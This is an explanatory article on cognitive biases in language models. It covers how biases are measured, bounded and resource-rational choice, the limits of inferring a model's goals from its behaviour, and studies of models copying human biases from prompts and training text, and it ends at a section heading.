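# Simulated human biases and a language model's own decision limitations

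## What is a bias in a language model, and what could explain it?

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement or choice caused by something that should not affect it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in the 1970s and early 1980s. In their experiments, people's estimates moved closer to irrelevant numbers they had seen, and their choices changed when the same outcomes were described in different words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often show the same kinds of shift. Researchers disagree about the cause. It matters to anyone who wants to know what a model is pursuing, because the model's choices alone are not enough to tell.

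### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings, called parameters. Its developers run a huge collection of mostly human-written text through it and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To continue a forum argument or a physics exam convincingly, a model has to learn not only grammar but also facts, styles and habits of reasoning, including faulty habits. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given, such as the opening of a letter.

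Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of its replies, or reward it for completing tasks. In each case, they adjust its parameters to make the approved kind of answer more likely.

Human text has authors and speakers, so a model that predicts it can also portray characters such as a worried patient or a swindler. A character like this, with its own traits and aims, is called a persona. The Assistant is the persona that a post-trained model portrays by default when it answers users. How far the underlying system shares the Assistant's traits is an open question.

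### How researchers measure a bias

The usual test for a bias compares a model's answers to two versions of one question, a neutral control and a treatment that adds a feature that should not affect the answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, and tested 20 models on them.

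One of their pairs tests anchoring, the influence of a number on a later estimate. The model takes the role of a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control prompt, it chooses the manager's allocation from eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt only adds a question before this one, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

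Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 pairs from this collection and gave each version to each model ten times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The bias score is the difference between the two averages, scaled to the length of the answer list:

s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

Here C is the average option number under the control prompt, T is the average under the treatment prompt, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people show. The score runs from −1 to 1.

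As an invented example, suppose the model's ten control choices average option 5 (40%) and its ten treatment choices average option 6.6 (56%). With eleven options and k = +1, the score is (6.6 − 5) / 10 = +0.16. If the anchor had pushed the treatment average down to option 3.4, the score would be −0.16. The most common form of Malberg and colleagues' score instead divides the difference by the larger of the two answers. A move from 40% to 56% would then score 16/56, or about 0.29, so the sizes of scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

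A model can score zero and still answer badly, since it may choose badly in both versions. The method also works only if the added feature is irrelevant. A manager who hears "more than 87%?" might reasonably infer that somebody in the company finds such a share plausible. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this by presenting the same numbers both as the output of a random generator and as a figure from a reliable source. If the model's estimate shifts toward a number described as random, that shift is much harder to defend as a sensible use of evidence.

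### How common the biases are

In an early test, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in people's choices between gambles.

The broadest count since then is *The Bias is in the Details* by Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025). Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 decision scenarios for eight biases, collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models, and recorded how often each model gave the answer the bias predicts. Averaged over the eight biases, that share ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rates for individual biases, averaged here over the study's five levels of prompt detail, differ widely.

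| Bias | Example of a biased answer | Share of biased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Guessing a stranger's job from their clothes | 53% |
| Framing | Preferring a surgeon with "83% success" to one with "11% mortality" | 47% |
| Overattribution | Rejecting a qualified but irritable candidate as a poor fit | 43% |
| Prospect theory | Taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average | 40% |
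| Interpretation | Reading ambiguous laughter as friendly or hostile | 39% |
| Anchoring | Estimating Florida's population from a much smaller traffic figure | 37% |
| Availability | Choosing to drive after hearing of one emergency landing | 17% |
| Confirmation | Asking for flu medicine because flu was the first guess | 12% |

Knipper and colleagues had no control version to subtract, so these shares include some biased answers that would turn up by chance and are not bias scores. In one item, the model has to say who is more likely to be a photographer: casually dressed Benjamin, formally dressed James, or either one. A program that picked at random would name Benjamin, the stereotyped choice, a third of the time.

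Larger models gave fewer biased answers, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average share of biased answers fell from 57% at half a billion parameters to 39% at 7 billion and 31% at 32 billion, and stayed there at 72 billion. Size also mattered more for some biases than for others. Across the 45 models, it accounted for about 20% of the variation in interpretation bias, 2% in anchoring and less than 1% in representativeness. On representativeness, the largest Qwen2.5 model did slightly worse than the smallest, with 60% biased answers compared with 57%.

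In newer models, some biases run opposite to the human direction. Across Kraishan's seven models, from four developers, only anchoring went in the human direction, with an average score of +0.163 and a positive average in every model. Framing averaged −0.336. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, averaged −0.586, but results varied so much across the five test items that the 95% interval ran from −0.914 to +0.031. Malberg and colleagues had found positive averages for all three biases in older models. The two studies used different methods as well as different models, so the change of sign has no single obvious cause. Kraishan tentatively suggests that training models to give "rational" answers has pushed them past neutral. The framing score of −0.336 still means that wording affects their answers.

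Whether more capable models anchor less is also unsettled. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites Huang and colleagues, who found weaker anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It also cites Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models still anchored when told to ignore the number.

### Ideal, bounded and resource-rational choice

To call an answer biased, one needs a standard to hold it against. The classic standard, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set it out, is the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the chooser's point of view. The ideal chooser takes each action in turn, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total:

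a* = the action a that maximises Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and u(o) is its utility. The formula does not account for the time and computation needed to evaluate it. A real chooser may need a lot of both, and for many problems the exact calculation is infeasible.

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the decider's mind, an idea called bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose a shopper has fifty phone contracts to choose from. An ideal chooser would evaluate all fifty and take the best, while a satisficer would set a limit, perhaps $20 a month, and sign the first contract below it.

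Simon's idea allows any procedure that respects a mind's limits, including some that waste its limited capacity. The shopper's $20 limit, for example, may be far too generous. Lieder and Griffiths add the requirement that a resource-rational chooser make the best use of limited computation, even where the result departs from the ideal choice. A resource-rational shopper keeps comparing contracts until the expected saving from one more is worth less than the time it takes to read it. That shopper will sometimes miss the cheapest contract, but no better procedure was available within the same limits. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* applies this reasoning to people's numerical estimates, so even a textbook bias like anchoring need not be a sign of bad design.

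A simpler model of imperfect choice leaves out where the errors come from. In it, a noisily rational chooser picks better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially with their value. All of these models are candidate planners. A planner is the procedure, good or bad, that turns an agent's goals into actions, and a reward function describes those goals numerically. Anyone who infers a reward function from behaviour has to assume a planner first, and that assumed planner is the baseline.

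### Three explanations of a refused bet

An invented case makes the competing explanations easier to compare. In 100 separate runs, an experimenter offers a post-trained model a bet on a fair coin that wins $6 on heads and loses $5 on tails. The bet is worth 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $5 = +$0.50 on average, and refusing it is worth $0. The model accepts in 45 runs. An ideal chooser that valued every dollar equally and cared about nothing else would accept in all 100. In a count like that of Knipper and colleagues, the 55 refusals are the biased answers.

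A simulated bias is one that a model shows because it imitates the people in its training text or a human-like character. On this explanation, the model often refuses such a bet because those people, or the character it portrays, would often refuse it.

A system's own limitation is a departure from the best choice caused by limits in its computation, information or learned procedure. Here the model's goal is to maximize dollars, but it combines the two outcomes so unreliably that its answers split almost evenly.

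A bias reflects the model's own preference when the model departs from the expected choice because it aims at something other than what the observer assumed. The model then gives weight to something besides average winnings, such as avoiding losses, and so values the bet about as much as no bet.

The first two have some support as general causes of bias. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, traces biases partly to human errors in the training text and partly to the design of the models. In the standard design, each word can draw only on the words before it, which predisposes a model to give undue weight to the order of information, whatever text it learned from. An order effect of this kind can therefore resemble a human bias without having been learned from human text.

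More than one explanation can be true at once. A model might portray a cautious character and also make arithmetic mistakes, so that the imitation lowers its acceptance rate and the mistakes make its individual answers less consistent. A bias can also have a different cause in a model than in people. If human anchoring comes from limited time and attention, a model that reproduces it from text is copying the effect of limits it may not have.

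Some habits from post-training don't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. Song and colleagues name human ratings as another cause of bias, because training on them aligns a model with raters who have their own biases. If raters preferred replies that sounded responsible whenever money was at stake, the model might refuse the coin toss in most runs even though its arithmetic was correct. The refusal could count as a simulated bias, since the Assistant is a cautious character, although the caution came from ratings and may exceed what is common in human text. It could count as a limitation of learned procedure, although the model can work out the better choice. It could even be a preference, if post-training gave the system a lasting aim of avoiding risk, but a habit that appears only when a question sounds like gambling is weak evidence of such an aim.

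## Why can a model's choices alone not show what it is pursuing?

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a paper that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000.

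Many tasks, such as scrambling an egg well, are easier to demonstrate to a robot than to capture in a formula that rewards it for doing them. The largest application of learning from demonstrations that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

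The observer first assumes a planner, then works out what that planner would do under each candidate reward function and keeps the candidates whose predicted behaviour is closest to the real behaviour. If the assumed planner is wrong, the inferred goal can be wrong too.

Some ambiguity remains even with the right planner. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential", which works like a bonus the agent collects when it reaches a situation and gives back when it leaves. Paying someone $10 to enter a room and charging them $10 to leave it does not change their best route through the building. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the same behaviour stays best.

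### Reading the coin bet

The usual assumption is a noisily rational planner, which chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

V(a) is the value of option a according to the reward function, and the sum runs over all available options b. The parameter β is the chooser's sensitivity to value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the chooser picks the best option almost every time. Economists call this formula the logit model.

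The model in the earlier example accepted, in 45 of 100 runs, a fair coin bet that wins $6 or loses $5. If refusing is worth zero and the bet is worth V, the formula becomes

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × V))

For a model that aims only at dollars, V is +0.50. With β = 1 it would accept in 62% of runs. Lower sensitivity brings the rate down towards 50%, but never below it, because noise alone cannot make the worse option the more popular one. A rate of 45% therefore does not fit a noisy money-maximiser. (In only 100 runs, a model that answered at random would accept 45 times or fewer about 18% of the time, so take 45% here as the rate over many thousands of runs.)

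The obvious repair is to let losses count more than gains. If the model weights each lost dollar by L, the bet is worth 0.5 × 6 − L × 0.5 × 5 = 3 − 2.5L. Setting β to 1 and solving for the observed rate gives

3 − 2.5L = ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.20, so L ≈ 1.28

The loss weight L inferred from a model's choices depends on the assumed sensitivity β. In the coin example, a 45% acceptance rate implies an L of 1.28 if β = 1, but about 2.0 if β = 0.1. A second bet would help distinguish these cases. If the prize rose to $10, a model with β = 1 and L = 1.28 would accept in 86% of runs, and one with β = 0.1 and L = 2.0 in 50%. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses the same problem in estimating several goal weights at once by making the weights add up to one.

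Testing the model on more bets cannot show whether the 1.28 weight on losses belongs to its reward function or its planner. If the weight is in the reward function, avoiding the loss of a dollar matters more to the model's goal than winning one. If it is in the planner, the model's goal is to gain dollars, but it overweights losses when it compares options. Both versions multiply losses by 1.28 before choosing, so they make the same choices on every possible bet.

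A false belief could also explain the same choices. With β = 1, a money-maximiser that put the chance of heads at 43.6% would also accept in 45% of runs. The three accounts imply different behaviour if a developer removed the noise and corrected any flaw in the planner.

| What the model aims at | How it plans | Acceptance now | Acceptance after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, with losses weighted by 1.28 | Noisily, otherwise correctly | 45% | 0% |
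| Dollars | Noisily, and overweights losses by 1.28 | 45% | 100% |
| Dollars | Noisily, and puts heads at 43.6% | 45% | 100% |

The false belief is at least easy to detect. If the bet paid out on tails instead, the model with that belief would accept in 77% of runs, while the other two would stay at 45%.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models medical cases and asked for the probability of disease in one conversation and a decision in another, to measure beliefs separately from choices. They then fitted the penalties that each model seemed to attach to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision. These penalties accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions. When the prompt also included the model's own probability estimate, the share rose to between 85% and 100%, but the fitted penalties changed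 substantially. This change in the model's apparent goal suggests that the penalties describe its behaviour under one prompt better than they describe a lasting aim.

### Why any goal fits any behaviour

The problem with the coin bet also arises more generally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. They call this complete description of behaviour the policy, π. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if p(R) = π.

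Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Further observation cannot help, because this holds even when the observer knows the full policy.

This matters to anyone who acts on the inferred goal. Regret is the value lost by following one policy when another would have served the goal better. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy a helper follows, some reward function consistent with the evidence gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

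A planner that ignores its own goal seems contrived, and a researcher might want to exclude such cases by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner-goal pairs of this kind, which they call degenerate. Their policies are deterministic, so the pairs apply to the coin bet if each run's random seed counts as part of the situation.

- The reward is zero everywhere and the planner always returns π. On this account the model aims at nothing, and accepts or refuses out of fixed habit.
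- The reward is 1 for whatever action the agent in fact takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The model is now perfectly rational, and its aim is to accept in exactly those runs in which it accepted.
- The reward is −1 for the action taken and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The model now dislikes every choice it makes and reliably makes the one it dislikes most.

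Another construction works on any pair of reward function and planner, including a sensible one. It reverses the sign of the reward function and replaces the planner with one that reverses the sign back before planning, so the behaviour stays the same. A model that aims to gain money and plans fairly well therefore makes the same choices as one that aims to lose money and plans backwards.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

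When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this rule to pairs made up of a goal and a way of choosing actions to pursue it. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the rule favours the wrong pairs.

Applying a planner to a reward function yields a policy, so any such pair that explains a model's behaviour also contains that behaviour. The shortest program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because each consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 point for doing what the policy does". Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the policy unchanged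 and adds only two minus signs, so a preference for short programs does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

A sensible account of a person probably needs a longer program. The policy already includes how much an irrelevant number shifts what the person will pay, and that the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine, but a sensible account also has to settle whether the shift is a mistake or part of what the person wants. People's judgements on such matters vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so any particular verdict adds information that is not in the policy.

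Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, some degenerate pairs still score as simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three listed pairs, but other artificial pairs could divide the complexity in any proportion.

The theorem that any reward fits any policy is proved, but the simplicity argument is only semi-formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and the result holds for "reasonable" languages, a standard that ultimately rests on intuition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even if the conjecture were false, the reversed pair would still be almost as simple as the sensible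 one.

### Evidence other than behaviour

The theorem still allows some goals to be more likely than others, and it still allows goals to be known. People judge one another's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone.

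The theorem also covers only evidence from behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She might want the money and be judging her chances from her cards, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging from his confidence that he will. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure would see which quantity she computes and whether she calls when it is high or low, but would still have to establish that the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean.

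The developers of a language model can examine its parameters and internal activity, and they know what text and rewards they trained it on. The theorem does not take any of this evidence into account. Comparable inspection of a person is mostly impossible.

### Building the planner in, or learning it

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds known human biases into the planner. One is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $100 in 30 days is worth less than $110 in 31 days (3.23 against 3.44). Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110, then abandons the plan and takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

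Evans and colleagues describe a walker who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A noisily rational planner has to treat either the route or the final choice as an error. Their biased planner can infer that the walker preferred the café but failed to foresee the temptation. In another test, the walker chose donuts twice and the café once. The biased planner gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are close to an even split, but a planner without the bias reached the opposite conclusion.

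This approach works only if the observer has picked the right bias. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that inference tolerates no error in the assumption of perfect planning, but many kinds of error in the assumption of noisy rationality. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues summarise the limit of that tolerance in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), where they say the real agent must take the best action more often than any other. A model that aims at dollars but accepts the coin bet in only 45% of runs fails that condition, so an observer who assumed noisy rationality would misread its goal.

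Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to assume that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the agent plans nearly optimally or that the observer already knows its reward function in some of the tasks.

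The idea was tested on twelve simulated agents moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half also chose noisily. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal. On average, a neural network trained to imitate an optimal planner scored 67%, one trained to imitate a noisily rational planner scored 80%, and one that learned the planner from tasks with known rewards scored 90%. A method that started from an optimal planner and then adjusted it scored about 86%. Without that starting point, the score was close to zero, as one would expect from the theorem.

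The learned planners were also imprecise. For an optimal agent, an exact planning calculation scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation scored only 9% when the agent chose noisily. Schwarzer and colleagues have since come close to the maximum score on this benchmark by skipping the planner and training a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. Their method needs examples of behaviour with known rewards, and the new behaviour must come from the same source as those examples.

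Cases where a language model's goal is known are hard to find. Abels and colleagues come closest by telling three models what to value, using 24 profiles that differed in their concern for the model's own winnings, a partner's winnings, equality and the environment. The models then played three games about shared resources. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate the goal weights together with five features of the planner, including noise, short-sightedness and a tendency to repeat the last move. Their starting assumptions favour near-optimal planning, much as Shah and colleagues' do.

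The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The estimates for individual profiles were less reliable. When the models were told to care only about the environment, a weight of 1, the estimates averaged 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the third game, or the assumed planner may have fitted that game badly, and we cannot tell which from the choices alone.

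With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and a partner's winnings about equally in simple one-off allocation questions, but gave the partner's winnings almost no weight in the games.

### Bounds in place of a single answer

An observer can also work out which answers the behaviour rules out, rather than look for a single answer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) do this for an agent's choices in new circumstances in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect, that this model is correct about the effects of the agent's decisions in the original environment, and that the observer can see the utility. The rest of the agent's internal model is unknown.

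Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients recover if they get B, and half of them (20% of all patients) recover if they get A. Suppose a second drug puts every patient's blood pressure at that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to the treatments at that level, so the AI might believe anything about them.

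In the worst case for B, the AI believes that all of the 60% would recover with A and none would with B, so the recovery rates are 80% for A and 40% for B. In the worst case for A, it believes the reverse, and the rates are 20% for A and 100% for B. The AI may therefore regard B as anything from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. This range is narrower than −100 to +100, but either treatment could still be the better one.

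Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. This is more likely to be possible if the new condition was common in the original data. If the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer cannot use the AI's behaviour to rule out any decision.

The bounds also widen when the AI pursues a stand-in for the observed utility. Suppose the AI's measure of success counts at least 90% of real recoveries. The range for B then widens to between 64 points worse and 82 points better. If we don't know how the two measures are related, the range is the full −100 to +100.

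These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because they assume a competent planner and, in the main case, a known goal. They narrow down what such an agent will do next, but an observer who knows neither a model's goal nor its flaws cannot rely on those assumptions.

### When the planner predicts human text

A language model's choices could come from a kind of planner that has no close counterpart in people, a predictor of human text. Suppose 45% of human-written continuations of a prompt like the coin bet accept the bet. A base model that predicted such text perfectly would accept in 45% of runs, whatever goal an observer attributed to it. The observer could say the model pursues accurate prediction, but then its refusals would not be evidence that it is averse to losing money.

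In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is the pair with zero reward and a fixed policy. For a person that pair is absurd, because we have strong independent reasons to think that people want things. For a base model it comes close to describing the training, which rewarded likely text and not monetary gains. Post-training complicates this because the refusals may then fit the Assistant's aims, whether or not the underlying system shares them.

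The noisily rational formula is also less informative for language models than it looks. A model gives every possible next word a raw score and, at the standard setting, turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this match to interpret the scores as utilities when the model must answer with a single word or symbol. If "accept" and "refuse" were the only two answers, an acceptance rate of 45% would correspond to a score gap of −0.20, the same number as in the loss-weight calculation. But any pair of probabilities would give some gap, including those of a pure text predictor, so a good fit on one question is not evidence of a goal. The paper describes such one-word choices as fast, associative heuristics.

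A model is less likely to be consistent across many questions by accident, and economists have tests for this consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models' results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends treating the results as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function. Even a perfectly consistent model might have a loss weight of its own or might be reproducing that of a consistent human character. To tell which, we would need evidence about where the 45% comes from, such as a comparison with the base model or a measure of what the system can work out.

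## What shows that models copy biases from human text?

Training rewards a base model for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. But a model learns from many writers at once, and some of their mistakes cancel out, so copying explains some biases better than others.

### Which errors survive averaging

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when a model that only imitates can outperform everyone it imitates. In their setup, several experts answer the same questions and the model learns the mixture of their answers. If half the experts always say A and half always say B, the model gives each answer half the time. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them.

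Lowering the model's temperature changes this. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the learned probabilities stay as they are, and near 0 the model almost always gives the most likely answer. This amounts to taking a vote among the experts and choosing the most popular answer.

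Suppose 30% of writers know the right answer to a question and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, with 7% giving each. A model that learned from these writers is right 30% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always at temperatures near 0. If 50% of writers instead share one misconception and 30% still know the right answer, the model is still right 30% of the time at temperature 1, but near 0 it repeats the misconception almost every time.

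Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a set ceiling. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

The likely reason is that weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move gets the most votes. In common positions, moves varied most in the games with the lowest ceiling and least in the games with the highest, so the games with the highest ceiling had fewer idiosyncratic errors to cancel. The improvement also came mainly from a few positions. For the model with the ceiling of 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by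 more than five in some positions.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with facts about a fictional world. Each simulated expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random, independently of the other experts. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

In practice, people who know little about a topic often share the same misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still do well if experts write more than other people about what they know. A lawyer, for instance, is more likely than a passer-by to write about contract law. Whether a model picks up an error therefore depends on how common the error is in text on the topic, which may differ from how common it is among people.

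Cognitive biases push many people in the same direction, so a vote can preserve or even exaggerate them. In the earlier coin bet, an acceptance rate of 45% corresponded to a score gap of −0.20. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap grows to −2.0 and the acceptance rate falls to 12%. A model can therefore be more biased than the people it learned from, so an exaggerated bias could still come from human text.

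### Copying what the prompt says people do

The averaging argument predicts which errors a model should copy, but it does not show that any particular bias was copied. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested for copying directly by telling models how people behave and then asking the models for their own choices. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with 100 separate sessions per model in each condition.

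Their first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In half of the sessions, the prompt included statements that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In the other half, the preferences were reversed. The model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure amount in one of the currencies. Each model was offered the same sure amounts in both currencies, so a general preference for safe options could not explain a difference in choices between the currencies.

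The models favoured the currency that people favoured, but less often when doing so meant accepting less than the lottery's value. When the sure amount was 10, equal to the lottery's value, the models took it in the popular currency but not in the other one in 37.5% of sessions. When the sure amount was 5, half the lottery's value, the share fell to 17.0%.

This could be sensible, because people may have a good reason for preferring Tenits that the prompt leaves out, and a popular currency may be easier to spend. The second study tried to rule out these explanations by swapping the amounts, so that people now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would choose this way, so the choices are not evidence that people prefer Tenits as a currency.

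The models favoured the chosen currency anyway, and again less so when it cost them more. GPT-4o's written answers inferred a human preference for that currency in every session. The effect was about as strong as in the first study. (The paper puts it at 0.72 standard deviations, and gives both 0.61 and 0.82 for the first study, so it is unclear which effect was larger.)

The prompt's wording may have made this mistake more likely. In both studies, the prompt began with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", then listed choices as if to illustrate the difference. A reader who expects examples to be relevant might conclude, as the models did, that people like Tenits better. That inference is still invalid, because the examples don't support it.

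In the third study, the prompt described an experiment in which people could accept or refuse six coin bets. Each bet won $6 on one side of the coin and lost between $2 and $7 on the other. One version of the prompt described loss-averse people, 60% of whom refused the bet that could lose $5. Another described gain-seeking people, 80% of whom accepted that bet. The described experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. The model then decided whether to accept the same bets itself.

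The fourth study replaced the fictional experiment with the abstract of one of three real papers. Each paper pooled earlier research on loss aversion to estimate how much more people weight a loss than an equal gain, and the estimates were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated each model's loss weight from the largest loss it accepted and the smallest it refused. If a model accepts a $4 loss but refuses a $5 loss when the possible gain is $6, its weight is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

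| What the prompt described | GPT-4o's loss weight | Qwen's loss weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract with a human loss weight of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract with a human loss weight of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The number of participants made no significant difference. This is hard to justify, because a 60–40 split among 43 people could easily occur by chance in an evenly divided population.

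The abstract with the middle estimate, 1.31, led to choices between those produced by the other two. GPT-4o accepted 105% more bets after the abstract with the weakest loss aversion than after the one with the strongest, while Qwen accepted only 9% more. With full papers instead of abstracts, GPT-4o's weights were 1.52 and 1.08. GPT-4o adopted loss aversion even though the papers describe it as a bias.

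Cost had a less regular effect in the coin bets than in the currency studies. The report about other people changed GPT-4o's choices more on the bet with a possible $5 loss, where refusing gives up 50 cents on average, than on the bet with a possible $6 loss, where refusing costs nothing on average. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that GPT-4o was slightly loss averse to begin with, so it was closest to undecided on the bet with the $5 loss. In a follow-up where GPT-4o answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, the report changed its choices only when the possible gain and loss were equal.

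### From the prompt to the training text

These experiments show that a model's choices can follow a description of human behaviour in its prompt. They are not enough to establish that simulated bias explains the choices models make without such a description, such as refusing a bet when the prompt doesn't say what other people do. A model can use a figure in its prompt without having learned the same habit from its training text.

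Another problem with the study with abstracts is that its prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". The only relevant information was an estimate of how strongly people weight losses, so a model with no loss aversion could have given loss-averse answers by following the instruction. The other studies did not restrict the models in this way, and the currency studies asked for the models' "own preferences". Instruction-following therefore explains less of those studies' results, although a model may still take a description of other people's choices as a hint about how to answer.

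With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's loss weight was 1.09, which suggests that it copied little loss aversion from its training text. Psychology and economics textbooks commonly cover loss aversion, so the training text almost certainly contained many accounts of it, often with estimates near 2. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers on human biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies, but in their data this happened when the paper was in the prompt. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so outsiders can't check whether post-training removed a stronger bias.

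A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on texts that differ only in how the people in them treat losses. Both copies would then get the same bets, in prompts that don't describe anyone's behaviour.

### Do the biases come from the base model?

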